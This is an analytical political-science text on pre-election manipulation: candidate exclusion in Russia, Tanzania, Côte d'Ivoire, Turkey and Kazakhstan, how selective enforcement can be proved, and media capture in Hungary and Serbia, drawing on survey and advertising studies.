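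Another set of expert ratings scores elections from 0 to 100 and divides them into stages. Democracy Without Borders, summarising the results, singles out campaign finance and media coverage as needing improvement and calls the overall decline over ten years negligible. The United States had the same profile in 2024. Democracy Without Borders describes its vote counting as strong but notes significant concerns about district boundaries, media coverage and campaign finance. Few people would attribute American gerrymandering to the presence of foreign observers. Weakness in the early stages of elections is evidently common even where no one has had to abandon ballot stuffing, so ratings of which stages are worst at one point in time cannot show that governments have changed their methods.

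The experts' ratings are disputed. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, compared them with indicators that need little judgement, such as how well incumbents perform in elections. These indicators showed little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggest that the experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of heavy news coverage of threats to democracy. They do not rule out that leaders have switched to subtler methods, but argue that the existing evidence does not establish this.

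Knutsen and colleagues (2024), who work on V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that countable facts cover only part of what democracy means and miss the subtle methods modern governments are said to prefer. Elections that an incumbent lost are easy to count, but somebody has to judge whether a broadcaster was biased or an electoral commission was independent. Knutsen and colleagues also found little evidence that V-Dem's experts had become harsher over time.

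The reply does not settle the matter, because we would expect objective indicators to stay steady both if nothing had changed and if governments had become better at hiding what they do. Only expert judgement could decide between these possibilities, and that judgement is itself in question.

Manipulation that works should help incumbents win, however subtle it is, so Little and Meng can reasonably ask why incumbents have not been winning more often. One possible answer is that an incumbent who fully replaces fraud with media bias gets the same results as before. Another is that incumbents may have become less popular and needed more manipulation to win as often as they used to. Either explanation could be true, but together they make the claim that governments have shifted to less visible methods compatible with almost any set of election results.

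A better test would need an independent measure of how popular incumbents really were, which opinion polls cannot reliably provide in countries where people are afraid to answer. Researchers could also ask experts to rate written descriptions of old and new elections with the country and date removed. If experts gave the same scores to old and new elections with similar facts, growing pessimism would be a less likely explanation. The ratings would still miss anything the descriptions left out. Until researchers solve that problem, the objective indicators are a good reason to doubt claims of a dramatic worldwide decline, but they are little help in judging whether governments have changed their mix of methods while the total amount of manipulation stayed stable.

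### What early methods achieve for an incumbent

Even without observers, incumbents would have a reason to prefer pre-electoral manipulation if it gave them something that fraud could not. Donno and Roussias (2012) studied this possibility using 166 legislative elections held between 1990 and 2004 in Latin America, the Caribbean and the post-communist countries. They separated pre-election misconduct, such as intimidating opponents or controlling the news, from ballot fraud, and examined how each was related to the number of parties in parliament.

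To account for party size, they used the effective number of parties, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared seat shares. A parliament split 50%, 30% and 20% has 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6 effective parties. With a split of 70%, 20% and 10%, the figure falls to about 1.9 because the largest party holds more of the seats.

Pre-election misconduct was associated with about one fewer effective party, against an average of 3.7, after allowing for the electoral system, ethnic divisions and whether the country was a democracy. Ballot fraud had no significant association with the effective number of parties. Pre-election misconduct was also associated with two or three fewer parties winning at least 1% of the vote, against an average of about nine. This second effect came from methods that frighten parties away. Control of information did not reduce the number of parties that stood,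 but it seemed to weaken competition in parliament and possibly in the following election.

The difference makes sense, because ballot fraud moves votes between parties that are already on the ballot, while intimidation can stop a party from standing at all. But Donno and Roussias point out that a weak incumbent may turn to ballot fraud as a last resort. Such elections would already have several strong parties, which could hide any harm the fraud did. Their data come mostly from observer reports, so the reporting problem may affect this finding too. The number of parties also does not measure the incumbent's chance of survival, since a government that drives out small parties may then face one large opponent.

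Even so, the results give incumbents a reason to act early that doesn't depend on foreign disapproval. Harvey and Mukherjee found that protest tends to follow administrative fraud but not intimidation. This gives incumbents another reason to act early, since a ruling party can intimidate people long before the vote.

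## Keeping opponents off the ballot

An incumbent that keeps its strongest rival off the ballot does not need to steal that rival's votes. Nearly every country has rules about who may stand for office, so excluding a candidate can look like ordinary administration. Officials also tend to make these decisions weeks or months before election day, when few observers are in the country.

### Routes to exclusion

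An incumbent can exclude an opponent in several ways. The table describes how they typically work, though the details vary by country.

| Route | Who decides | Evidence needed | Timing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and nomination rules | Electoral commission | Invalid signatures or faulty papers | Soon after nominations close | To a court, often with only days to rule |
| Eligibility rules | Commission or constitutional court | A document on age, residence, nationality or education | At registration, or earlier if another body withdraws the document | To a court, though the case may outlast the election |
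| Criminal charges | Prosecutors and courts | Suspicion for detention, proof for conviction | At any time | To higher courts, over months or years |
| Disqualifying a party | Registrar, commission or court | A breach of party law or electoral rules | Any time up to nominations | To a court, though a late victory may leave no time to nominate |
| Refusing to register a party | Ministry or registrar | Too few members or a faulty application | Often years before the vote | To a court, or a new application |

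A signature rule requires candidates to submit a set number of supporters' signatures. Commission staff check them against official records and can strike out any with a wrong date, an old address or doubtful handwriting. The staff largely decide how strictly to check. Such rules also have a legitimate purpose, which is to keep frivolous candidates from crowding the ballot. In Italian local elections, signature rules reduce the number of candidates, competition and turnout, so a short ballot is not in itself a sign of abuse.

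Some nomination rules require support from officeholders instead of voters. When Russia restored elections for regional governors in 2012, it made candidates collect signatures from municipal deputies, many of whom belonged to the ruling party, United Russia. President Dmitry Medvedev added a provision limiting each deputy to one candidate, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Kremlin's Filter Facade* (2012). United Russia could therefore influence who its opponents were. When the opposition politician Alexei Navalny ran for mayor of Moscow in 2013, he could not collect enough deputies' signatures on his own. According to the political scientist Regina Smyth, the Presidential Administration and the incumbent mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, then asked United Russia's deputies to support Navalny's nomination, presumably to make the contest more convincing. Navalny won 27% of the vote, and Sobyanin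 narrowly avoided a second round.

Kazakhstan's eligibility rules require parliamentary candidates to be at least 25 and to have lived in the country for ten years, and they exclude anyone with an unexpunged criminal record, whatever the crime, according to the International Election Observation Mission's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026). Officials check conditions like these against documents from other institutions, such as universities or courts. An incumbent may therefore need influence over only one of those institutions to keep an opponent off the ballot, and the electoral commission can truthfully say that it applied the law.

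In many countries a criminal conviction disqualifies a person from standing for office. Russia's electoral commission cited Navalny's conviction when it refused to register him for the 2018 presidential election. Detention before trial can also stop a candidate from campaigning, and a prosecutor needs much less evidence to have somebody detained than to prove guilt.

Barring one candidate may fail if the opposition's supporters unite behind a substitute, as they did in Venezuela in 2024. Disqualifying a party removes all its candidates at once, including those running for local councils.

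An appeal does little good if the court rules after officials have printed the ballot papers, or if the incumbent controls the people who hear it. Under Kazakhstan's new rules, the president can appoint and dismiss the chair of the central electoral commission without parliament's approval, but will need that approval to appoint the other members.

### How Russian voters react to exclusion

Rejecting a candidate may also provoke less anger than falsifying votes. In *Candidate Filtering*, Szakonyi (2021) tested this with survey experiments in Russia. In May 2019, interviewers questioned 1,616 adults in 51 regions. Each respondent imagined a mayoral election in their own town and heard one of four randomly assigned pieces of news. A control group heard only that the electoral commission had decided to open more polling stations.

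The next table gives average responses from the appendix to *Candidate Filtering* (2020), separately for people who approved and disapproved of President Vladimir Putin. Anger is scored from 1 to 5, or 0 for people who thought the election would be fair. Willingness to protest, which included signing a petition, is scored from 1 to 5.

| News about the election | Anger, Putin's supporters | Anger, Putin's opponents | Protest, Putin's supporters | Protest, Putin's opponents |
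|---|---|---|---|---|
| More polling stations (control) | 2.79 | 3.78 | 2.27 | 2.85 |
| Independent candidate kept out | 3.19 | 3.76 | 2.18 | 2.73 |
| Carousel voting | 3.71 | 4.27 | 2.32 | 2.87 |
| Public employees pressed to vote | 3.99 | 4.39 | 2.39 | 2.94 |

In both groups, carousel voting caused about half a point more anger than excluding a candidate. Putin's opponents were no angrier about the exclusion than about the extra polling stations, perhaps because they already expected an unfair election. Pressure on public employees caused the most anger, even though it usually begins before election day, so voters do not excuse all early manipulation.

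The results for protest are much weaker. Szakonyi writes that willingness to protest fell markedly when the authorities blocked a candidate instead of tampering with the vote, but the difference is only 0.14 points in each group. Carousel voting hardly made people more willing to protest than the control news did. The experiment is good evidence that excluding candidates angers people less than tampering with the vote, but not that it greatly reduces the risk of an uprising.

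An earlier survey, of 1,612 adults in March 2018, measured willingness to vote in an imagined parliamentary election, again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.56 among people who heard no news about the campaign, 3.26 among those who heard that the main opposition candidate could not stand, and 2.66 among those who heard about carousel voting. The drop from hearing about the exclusion was a third of the drop from hearing about carousel voting.

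In *Elections with candidate filtering and two mechanisms of demobilization effect*, Chan and Ng studied turnout in Hong Kong after officials disqualified candidates who favoured self-determination or independence. They distinguish voters who stay at home because voting seems pointless from those who stay at home because they have nobody left to vote for. If most of those who stay at home supported the excluded candidate, lower turnout helps the incumbent win, though it may embarrass a government that wants to show mass support.

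Fraud can also alienate an incumbent's own voters. Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) found that core supporters of Russia's government are more likely to believe that elections are free and fair, and that they become significantly less supportive when they learn of fraud. In the 2019 survey, news of carousel voting raised anger among Putin's supporters by 0.9 points over the control group, while news of an excluded candidate raised it by 0.4. A government that depends on such voters has a reason to prefer excluding candidates to committing election-day fraud, even if it expects no protest.

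But respondents in 2019 heard about an unnamed independent in an imaginary local race, so their answers may be weak evidence of how people react when the authorities exclude a national leader whom millions support.

### Which candidates Russian officials rejected

Szakonyi also analysed 25,935 Russian mayoral races between 2005 and 2019, with about 106,000 would-be candidates. Commissions rejected about 8% of these candidates, and 10% of those from outside United Russia. These figures include some candidates whose registration the commissions withdrew later in the campaign.

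Most of the candidates whom commissions rejected were independents. Commissions turned away 9,461 of 67,528 independents, or 14%. After allowing for candidates' backgrounds and for differences between regions and years, they were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to reject an independent than a United Russia candidate. They rejected candidates from the Communists and other established opposition parties at about the same rate as United Russia's. These parties posed less of a threat than independents did. Communist candidates won 10% of the time, compared with 28% for the best-placed independent in each race, although counting only the best-placed independent overstates how well independents did.

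Some of the gap in rejection rates between independents and party candidates may come from honest mistakes, because an independent who has to collect signatures without a party organisation has more opportunities to make them. But mistakes alone don't explain why a university education and a business background each raised an independent's risk of rejection by a little over 1 percentage point, since well-qualified candidates should make fewer mistakes. Each earlier election victory lowered the risk by about 3 points for a United Russia candidate but did not lower it for an independent.

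Szakonyi concludes that commissions were much more likely to reject opposition candidates with governing experience. But the main estimates imply that each earlier victory raised an independent's chance of rejection by less than 1 percentage point. The data support the narrower claim that experience did not help independents get onto the ballot, even though it should help candidates file correct papers.

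Rejections were also slightly more common where the incumbent party was vulnerable, which is consistent with strategic exclusion. The risk of rejection was about 1 percentage point higher when the sitting mayor was not running, and 0.6 percentage points lower where the incumbent party's previous vote share was one standard deviation higher.

For each rejected independent who had previously won an election, United Russia's vote share was about 2.8 points higher, its chance of winning about 5 points higher and turnout 1 point lower. Szakonyi cautions that the circumstances that led a commission to reject a candidate may also have affected the vote. If commissions acted mainly where United Russia was weak, the true benefit to the party would be larger than these estimates.

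### Tanzania's 2025 election

Tanzania's government excluded its main challengers in three ways before the general election of 29 October 2025. Police arrested Tundu Lissu, the leader of the largest opposition party, CHADEMA, that April after a rally for reform, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanie* (2026). The Standard's *Tanzania opposition leader set for verdict in high-stakes treason trial* reports that prosecutors accused Lissu of inciting a boycott of the election. They charged him with treason, which can carry the death penalty. Tanzanian courts cannot grant bail for treason, so the charge kept him in custody throughout the campaign, regardless of the strength of the evidence.

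A few days after the arrest, the electoral commission disqualified CHADEMA because the party had not signed the electoral code of conduct by the deadline. This is the hardest part of the case to judge, because a commission may reasonably require every party to accept the same code, and CHADEMA was refusing to take part in the election without reforms. But a ban until 2030 that includes by-elections is a heavy penalty for not signing, and the commission announced it while the party's leader was in jail.

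The third excluded candidate won his appeal but was still kept off the ballot. Luhaga Mpina, a former minister, left the ruling party in August and became the presidential candidate of another opposition party, ACT-Wazalendo. The commission refused to accept his papers after the registrar of political parties ruled that ACT-Wazalendo had broken its own nomination rules. The High Court overturned that refusal in September. Within days, the commission disqualified Mpina again, this time upholding an objection from the attorney general, a member of the government.

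The exclusions also made it harder for the opposition to campaign. *How authoritarians win elections without stealing votes* (Amakoh, 2025) reports that CHADEMA depends on lone organisers who build support through people they know, because a disqualified party cannot hold large rallies. Amakoh suggests that governments may be disqualifying opponents because the public increasingly trusts the opposition. In surveys from 2021 to 2023, 45% of Tanzanians trusted opposition parties somewhat or a lot, which was above the average for 36 African countries. Such trust would give the government a motive, but a single round of surveys cannot show that trust was rising, and these surveys ended about two years before the election.

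The commission declared President Samia Suluhu Hassan the winner with almost 98% of the vote and reported turnout of 87%. Observers from the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc to which Tanzania belongs, concluded that voters in most areas could not express their democratic will. The African Union's mission reported ballot stuffing and found that the election did not meet the organisation's standards. Both missions criticised the exclusion of opponents. These verdicts were unusual because regional missions have often been lenient with member governments.

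When officials stuff ballots in a race without a serious challenger, it is more likely because the government wants an overwhelming result, or because local officials want to please their superiors, than because the government needs the votes to win. Either way, excluding opponents did not replace election-day fraud.

Excluding the opposition also did not prevent protest. Crowds took to the streets on election day, before there was a result to dispute, and the government imposed a curfew and cut off the internet. The UN human rights office later cited reports that hundreds of people had died. These protests are compatible with Tucker's explanation of why stolen elections cause uprisings, because an election without a real choice also wrongs many people on the same day. The Russian survey results probably apply better to the exclusion of minor candidates than to the removal of an entire opposition.

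Lissu's trial outlasted the election by a year, so his acquittal on the treason charge came far too late to affect the vote. The trial resumed on 10 August 2026 after an interruption of nearly six months, and the judges found that he had a case to answer, according to The Standard's *Tanzania court rules opposition leader has case to answer in treason trial*. In November, the court acquitted him of treason but sentenced him to four years in prison, the Sri Lankan news site Hiru News reported. The court then had to clarify which of three versions of its judgment was authentic, according to The Citizen's *Court clarifies authentic Lissu judgment amid confusion over three versions*.

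### Côte d'Ivoire and Turkey

In Côte d'Ivoire, which voted four days before Tanzania, the authorities excluded the leading opponents individually. A court removed Tidjane Thiam, the candidate of the largest opposition party, from the electoral roll because he had lost his Ivorian nationality when he became French in 1987. Thiam had given up his French citizenship to stand, but the decision was final. The former president Laurent Gbagbo was ineligible because of a criminal conviction. The incumbent, Alassane Ouattara, stood for a disputed fourth term and won about 90% of the vote.

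Each Ivorian exclusion had a legal basis, and the facts about Thiam's passport were not in doubt. To prove manipulation, an observer would have had to show that officials had overlooked the same problem in other people. Unlike Robert Guei in 2000, Ouattara faced no strong opponent.

Turkey began excluding Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's main rival, from the next presidential election about three years before it was due. The constitution requires presidential candidates to have a degree. On 18 March 2025, Istanbul University annulled İmamoğlu's degree, citing irregularities in his 1990 transfer from a university in northern Cyprus. The police detained him in a corruption investigation the next day, just before his party was due to choose him as its presidential candidate.

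The annulment of İmamoğlu's diploma is now final, though he can still take the case to the Constitutional Court. Medyascope's *Danıştay karar verdi* (2026) reported on 19 November that the Council of State, the highest administrative court, had rejected his appeal, although his lawyers said the decision had not yet appeared in the courts' electronic system. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top administrative court upholds annulment of İmamoğlu’s diploma* dates the ruling to 25 November. The following day, the Constitutional Court ruled by 14 to 1 that İmamoğlu's long detention had not violated his rights, according to bianet's *High courts uphold İmamoğlu’s diploma annulment, find no rights violation in detention* (2026). He remains in jail and faces a separate charge of forging documents connected with the degree.

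The Turkish government thus has two independent ways to keep İmamoğlu off the ballot. He would need his degree back to run, and even then the corruption case might keep him in prison. The university annulled the degrees of 28 people at once, not only his, but it did so 35 years after his transfer and in the week when his party was choosing its candidate.

### Exclusion before nomination in Kazakhstan

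In Kazakhstan's parliamentary election of 23 August 2026, the authorities registered 545 candidates on seven party lists, virtually everyone the parties nominated, but all seven parties supported the policies of President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. The central electoral commission received no complaints, and observers found no substantiated reports that officials had unduly refused or restricted campaign events.

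Several earlier decisions had produced this result. Independents had won seven seats in 2023, but a new constitution that took effect on 1 July ended their right to stand. Only registered parties could nominate candidates, and only from among their own members. Opposition groups had tried and failed to register parties. A deputy justice minister spoke of 17 applications in 2023 and 2024, but the ministry did not publish their outcomes on its website.

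The authorities moved faster for Adilet, a new party whose stated aim was to advance the president's policies. Its leader had run the Presidential Administration until 5 May. They registered the party on 1 June, and within two weeks it had agreed to merge with the ruling party, Amanat. Meanwhile, parliament had passed the package of laws adapting the electoral system to the new constitution in less than two weeks.

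Gábor Hajdu, who led the short-term observers, spoke of "few genuine opportunities for independent candidacies" in ODIHR's *Kazakhstan’s elections were technically well prepared* (2026). Kazakhstan's rejection rate was close to zero because the people whom officials might have rejected never applied. An observer who studied only candidate registration would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

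As in Tanzania, excluding opponents early did not lead to a clean election day. Observers gave negative ratings to more than a third of the vote counts they watched, and they saw far fewer people voting than the official turnout figures implied. There was no opposition party to defeat, so the most plausible reason to inflate turnout was to make the new parliament look popular. The two elections are evidence against the idea that an incumbent gives up fraud once it has removed its opponents, though they cannot show what the governments would have done without observers.

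### Proving selective enforcement

Democracies exclude candidates too. Brazil's electoral court barred former president Jair Bolsonaro from office in 2023 for abusing his power during the previous year's election campaign, and election commissions routinely reject candidates with faulty papers. An opponent's exclusion therefore doesn't prove manipulation by itself. If the rule is reasonable, an observer has to show that officials enforced it selectively, applying it to opponents but not to others in the same position.

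In *Selections before elections*, Bækken (2015) studied selective enforcement of election law in Russia, where opposition candidates complained that commissions blocked them on legal grounds but applied the law differently according to party. Prosecutors can also apply the law selectively. As many as 15% of Russian mayors faced criminal charges over 11 years, according to FIIA's *Glitches in the Kremlinʼs politics of Fear*. Some of the corruption was no doubt real, but a prosecution based on sound evidence is still selective if prosecutors ignore equally corrupt mayors who are loyal.

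Comparing rejection rates by party can overstate selective enforcement, because one party may submit more faulty applications. Suppose 100 ruling-party candidates and 100 opposition candidates apply, and 20 of the ruling party's applications and 30 of the opposition's contain a serious fault. The commission rejects 2 of the 20 and 27 of the 30, so the rejection rates are 2% and 27%, a gap of 25 points. If the commission had rejected nine-tenths of the faulty applications on both sides, the ruling party would have lost 18 candidates and the opposition 27. The opposition's extra mistakes therefore explain 9 points of the gap, and selective enforcement explains the other 16.

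An observer needs to see the applications the commission accepted, and any faults in them, to make this calculation. Commissions seldom publish accepted applications, and a ruling-party candidate whose bad signatures were accepted has no reason to reveal them. Domestic observers or opposition parties could ask a court to order the applications' release, or submit all candidates' signatures to the same independent check. A presidential race, however, may have only one or two exclusions, too few to calculate a meaningful rate.

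The timing is suspicious if officials have known about a problem for years and act on it only when the person becomes a serious candidate. The innocent explanation is that nobody examined the politician's records until a presidential run drew the attention of journalists and rivals. Observers can test that explanation by finding out who began the inquiry, when they obtained the information, and whether they also examined the records of pro-government candidates.

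The way officials handle a case can also be evidence of manipulation. They may let one candidate correct an error but not another, depart from their own earlier rulings, or find a new objection as soon as a court rejects the old one, as happened to Mpina. A charge that collapses after the election suggests that the evidence was weak from the start, though prosecutors also lose cases they brought in good faith. No single sign is conclusive, but several together are hard to explain as routine administration.

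When a rule on who can run is itself the problem, observers have to judge it against international commitments, as they did with Kazakhstan's ban on independent candidates. They do not have to prove the motive behind it. Checking for selective enforcement would miss the problem, because the ban applied equally to everyone, as would a law requiring every candidate to have the president's approval.

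### How observable exclusion is

Excluding an opponent often leaves a record that observers can study even if they arrive later. An election commission's refusal has a date and usually a written reason, and an arrest makes the news. Observers have much less to examine when a ministry does not answer a party's application, or when a potential candidate sees what happened to others and decides not to apply.

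Exclusions can be hard to attribute to the government because the body that made the decision, though publicly known, is often a court, commission or university that is formally independent of it. The attorney general's objection to Mpina is unusual because it links an exclusion directly to a member of the government. In İmamoğlu's case, the university and the courts can each say they reached their own conclusions, and outsiders have to infer any coordination from appointments and timing.

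Keeping opponents off the ballot is the form of manipulation hardest to condemn as rule-breaking, because officials do it by enforcing a rule. For incumbents, this is an advantage over election-day fraud. Observers who cannot prove that officials enforced the rule selectively may be able to report only that the law is too restrictive, and governments can dismiss that criticism more easily.

The effect of keeping a candidate off the ballot is also hard to measure because official results don't show how many people would have voted for that candidate. Opinion polls from before the exclusion can provide a rough baseline if people feel free to answer honestly. Szakonyi needed thousands of mayoral races to estimate the benefit to United Russia, and even that estimate is uncertain. Observers of a national election have only one race to study, and in Kazakhstan they could not name the missing candidates.

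## Control of the media before and during the campaign

An incumbent who controls the news can make it difficult for rival candidates to reach voters, even after they get onto the ballot. Observers can easily identify and condemn open censorship, in which officials order outlets to drop stories. A government that wants foreign approval can instead get similar coverage by working through owners, advertisers, regulators and courts. Researchers call the result media capture, meaning that outlets are formally free but report in the government's interest.

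The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that dictators of the past mostly kept power by frightening people, while many recent ones keep it by managing information to convince people that they govern well. An educated minority knows otherwise, so the ruler buys these people off or keeps them from informing everyone else. The ruler uses violence sparingly, because open brutality would suggest to the public that the government is failing.

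If Guriev and Treisman are right, controlling the media makes an incumbent more popular between elections as well as during campaigns. But their account describes a tendency, and some governments, such as Tanzania's in 2025, still rely heavily on force. Media control also has limits, because people can compare economic news with the prices they pay.

### How a government gains control without a censor

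The simplest way to change what an outlet reports is for a friend of the government to buy it. Viktor Orbán led Hungary from 1998 to 2002 and from 2010 to 2026. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) reports that his college roommate, Lajos Simicska, owned the main right-wing daily, *Magyar Nemzet*, from 2000. Simicska's group bought several billboard companies in 2009, and a close business partner of his bought *Metropol*, a free tabloid, in 2011. By 2012, media with ties to the right had more than a quarter of both the print and the billboard markets.

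State advertising can make a friendly outlet profitable. State-owned firms, such as the national lottery and the utilities, accounted for about 26% of what Hungary's main advertisers spent on print between 1994 and 2016, and 15% of what they spent online. In 2015, the Center for International Media Assistance's *Soft Censorship and State Capture in Hungarian Media* described this use of state advertising as "soft censorship", because an outlet that depends on the government's advertising has a reason to avoid offending it. Hungary had no law requiring the state to distribute its advertising fairly, according to IPI-MJRC's *Media Capture Monitoring Report* (2024). Politicians can also influence private advertisers, and Atlatszo's *This is how politics distorts the advertising market in Hungary* describes threats and blackmail used to divert their money.

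Media regulators decide who may broadcast and which media companies may merge. After Orbán returned to power in 2010, a new media law alarmed the European Union, partly because it allowed very large fines. According to *The Art of Media War* (2022), by the Hungarian news site 444, the government gave way on the fines but kept the provisions that later mattered most, including its power over frequencies and mergers. Within two years, Simicska had gained access to prominent radio stations, and the media authority had blocked mergers that the government did not want. 444 believes the government included the most outrageous clauses as bait, though this is hard to prove.

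A government can control a public broadcaster without anyone buying it, because it can usually influence who runs it. Hungarian law formally protected the independence of public service media, but IPI-MJRC concluded that the government controlled their content, based on leaked communications and accounts from current and former employees.

Tax inspections and lawsuits put pressure on the remaining outlets. A small newsroom may spend months answering questions about its accounts or defending a libel case, and it doesn't recover most of that time and money even if it wins. Criminal cases can have the same effect. During Hungary's 2026 campaign, the investigative journalist Szabolcs Panyi faced an espionage case after reporting that the foreign minister had allegedly passed confidential information from EU meetings to his Russian counterpart. The government also limited its weekly press events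 to invited journalists, which allowed it to hinder critical reporting without going to court.

### The price of silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, modelled the bargain between a government and the media to explain why a commercial outlet would ignore a story that its audience wants. In a simple version, *n* independent outlets all have the same damaging story. If only one outlet reports it, that outlet attracts the whole audience for the story and earns *a*. If several report it, they share that amount.

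Suppose the government wants complete silence. Each outlet knows that if the others keep quiet, it can break the story alone and earn a. The government must therefore pay every outlet at least a, even though only one of them could ever earn that much. Paying has a cost of its own, because a government cannot simply hand over cash and has to use contracts or advertising that may be wasteful. If it costs the government τ to give an outlet benefits worth 1, the total price of silence is

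n × τ × a

and the government pays if this is less than R, the value to it of keeping the story from voters.

Szeidl and Szucs put τ at about 1.9 for advertising in Hungary. With that figure and a = 10, the government has to spend 19 on each outlet. If silence is worth R = 100 to the government, it will pay 95 to silence five outlets but not 114 to silence six. With six outlets, it therefore buys none of them, because in this model buying five is useless if voters can learn the story from the sixth.

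This protection depends on separate owners. If one person owns all six outlets, breaking the story on any of them earns that owner 10 in total, because the outlets would only take the audience from each other. The government can then buy silence for 19 instead of 114, or for 38 if there are two owners. Even hundreds of newspapers, stations and websites can be cheap to capture if they have few owners, so n should count owners who make independent decisions.

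The other methods also lower the price of silencing owners. Refusing a licence lowers n. Frightening private advertisers away from critical outlets lowers a, because a scoop then brings in less money. Halving a would cut the price of silencing six separate owners from 114 to 57. A government that can freely use state companies' advertising budgets may also find it easier to deliver favours, which lowers τ.

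In Hungary, the government kept paying for favourable coverage even though independent outlets such as the television channel RTL and the website Telex survived. The model can probably account for this if it is applied to each audience separately, since someone who gets all their news from public television and a local paper will not see Telex's scoop. By August 2018, pro-government investors owned all of Hungary's regional newspapers, according to Atlatszo. A reader who relied on one of those papers effectively had a single news outlet, however many websites there were in Budapest. A government that needs only some of the voters therefore does not have to pay every outlet to keep quiet.

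### Does money change coverage, and does coverage change votes?

Friendly coverage and state advertising often go together, but this alone does not prove that governments trade advertising for coverage. State companies might want to reach the readers of a conservative paper. Szeidl and Szucs tested for such a trade using monthly data on Hungarian advertising from 1994 to 2016, with private firms as the baseline because they had commercial reasons to advertise where the audience was.

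When the right was in government, state-owned firms shifted their advertising in the two leading dailies toward *Magyar Nemzet* by 37 percentage points relative to private firms, while under the left, state advertising roughly followed the market. The purchase of *Metropol* is even better evidence, because the ownership changed while the government stayed the same. Within a single month, the tabloid's share of state-owned firms' print advertising rose from 20% to 50%, while its share of private firms' advertising stayed low. A change in readership is very unlikely to explain such a rapid increase, since the paper was handed out in underground stations.

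After the right won the 2010 election, the share of state billboard advertising that went to Simicska's companies rose from 30% to over 80%, while their share of private firms' billboard advertising stayed below 30%. Billboards have no editorial line, so this suggests that the government was not just supporting newspapers whose values it shared.

Then Simicska and Orbán fell out. In February 2015, several senior journalists resigned from *Magyar Nemzet*, and Simicska insulted the prime minister in interviews the same day. The share of state-owned firms' print advertising that went to his two dailies fell from 60% to 20%. *Magyar Nemzet* had published about as few articles on government corruption as another right-wing daily, but after the split it published about as many as the main left-wing one. The reverse happened at Origo, one of the two largest news websites, after a business group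 with links to an ally of Orbán bought it in 2016. Its state advertising rose and its coverage of corruption fell, compared with its main competitor, Index.

These comparisons show that money and content changed together when ownership or loyalty changed. It is less clear which caused the other, because a new owner may sincerely support the government and would then have ordered friendlier coverage without being paid. In the published version of *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (2021), Szeidl and Szucs used a structural model to separate the two explanations and found that both ideology and the exchange of favors mattered. They also found that targeted advertising can change who owns the media, because it makes outlets more valuable to investors who support the government.

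The best-known evidence of how media control affects votes comes from Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government and viewers in some places could not receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared areas with and without access to NTV and found that the government's party did worse where people could watch it. NTV had political favourites of its own, so the comparison measures the effect of neutral news less than the effect of hearing a rival account of events, which is what matters to a government considering whether to take control of a critical channel.

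Together, the two studies support the argument that governments can buy coverage and that coverage can change votes. But they concern different countries, and Russian viewers in 1999 had far fewer alternatives to television than Hungarian voters have now. By 2026, 54% of Hungarians used social media as a source of news, according to ODIHR's *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 12 April 2026, Interim Report* (2026). An hour of biased television may not change as many votes today as it did then.

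### Hungary's media in the 2026 campaign

After the break with Simicska, the government's allies built a new group of outlets. One founded a daily, another bought local papers, and a government commissioner acquired TV2, one of the two main commercial channels. At first, these owners had no direct business ties to one another. Szeidl and Szucs compare the arrangement to divide and rule, since no single owner could again turn so much of the press against the prime minister.

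In the model, several owners are safer for a government than one but cost more. A merger in 2018 may have reduced this problem. Pro-government owners placed their outlets in one foundation, the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA), which brings together several hundred print, broadcast and online outlets. A foundation can coordinate coverage like a single owner, but it has no private proprietor who might fall out with the prime minister and take the outlets along.

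By the 2026 election, pro-government outlets made up over 80% of Hungary's traditional media, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), a joint report by six civil society groups. Orbán's party, Fidesz, faced TISZA, a new opposition party led by Péter Magyar. ODIHR monitored six television channels from 9 March and six news websites from 15 March. The table gives the International Election Observation Mission's figures for shares of airtime on three of the channels.

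| Channel | Government | Fidesz | Government and Fidesz together | TISZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (public, news only) | 43% | 22% | 65% | 29% |
| TV2 (private) | 51% | 21% | 72% | 26% |
| Hír TV (private, part of KESMA) | 20% | 60% | 80% | 18% |

M1 and TV2 gave TISZA more time than Fidesz, but the governing side had the advantage when the government's own time is included. A governing party can always get coverage through its ministers. Some of this coverage is ordinary news, since journalists should report ministers' decisions, and no formula determines how much is too much.

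Tone is better evidence of bias here than airtime. All three channels covered the government and Fidesz in a mostly positive or neutral tone and TISZA in a mostly negative one, so TISZA's 29% on M1 was largely time spent attacking it. The private channels RTL and ATV had the same events to report in the same weeks, and their coverage was balanced overall and neutral to critical toward all the main contestants. The events themselves are therefore unlikely to explain the bias on the other three channels. Of the websites, Origo favoured Fidesz, the tabloid Blikk did so less strongly, and the other four were neutral to critical toward everyone.

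M1 ran a series on the horrors of war that echoed the ruling party's warnings about Ukraine. TV2 showed advertisements from the government and state companies on similar themes. These advertisements helped the government both by funding a friendly channel and by spreading campaign themes.

There were almost no debates, so voters had little chance to compare the candidates directly. The media regulator took no effective action on biased coverage during the campaign, so most complaints went to the National Election Commission. The commission imposed the highest fine of the campaign, just under 2 million forints (about €5,200), for a series of violations by public service media. The supreme court then cut the fine to a sixth, less than €900, which was too little to deter a broadcaster from biased coverage of a national election.

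### Serbia in 2026

In Serbia's early parliamentary election on 25 October 2026, the ruling party of Aleksandar Vučić, until recently the president, faced the Student List, which grew out of the student protest movement. ODIHR's *Serbia, Early Parliamentary Elections, 25 October 2026* (2026) reported a "pronounced bias" in favour of the incumbent party in the media that observers monitored.

BiEPAG's *Serbia’s Media Landscape Ahead of the Elections* (2026) summarizes similar findings by the Serbian monitoring group CRTA. The public broadcaster and the national television channels gave the opposition even less airtime than in earlier campaigns and covered the Student List in a markedly negative tone. Critical local media also suffered cyberattacks. In both Serbia and Hungary, bias was visible in airtime as well as tone, and the public broadcaster took part in it.

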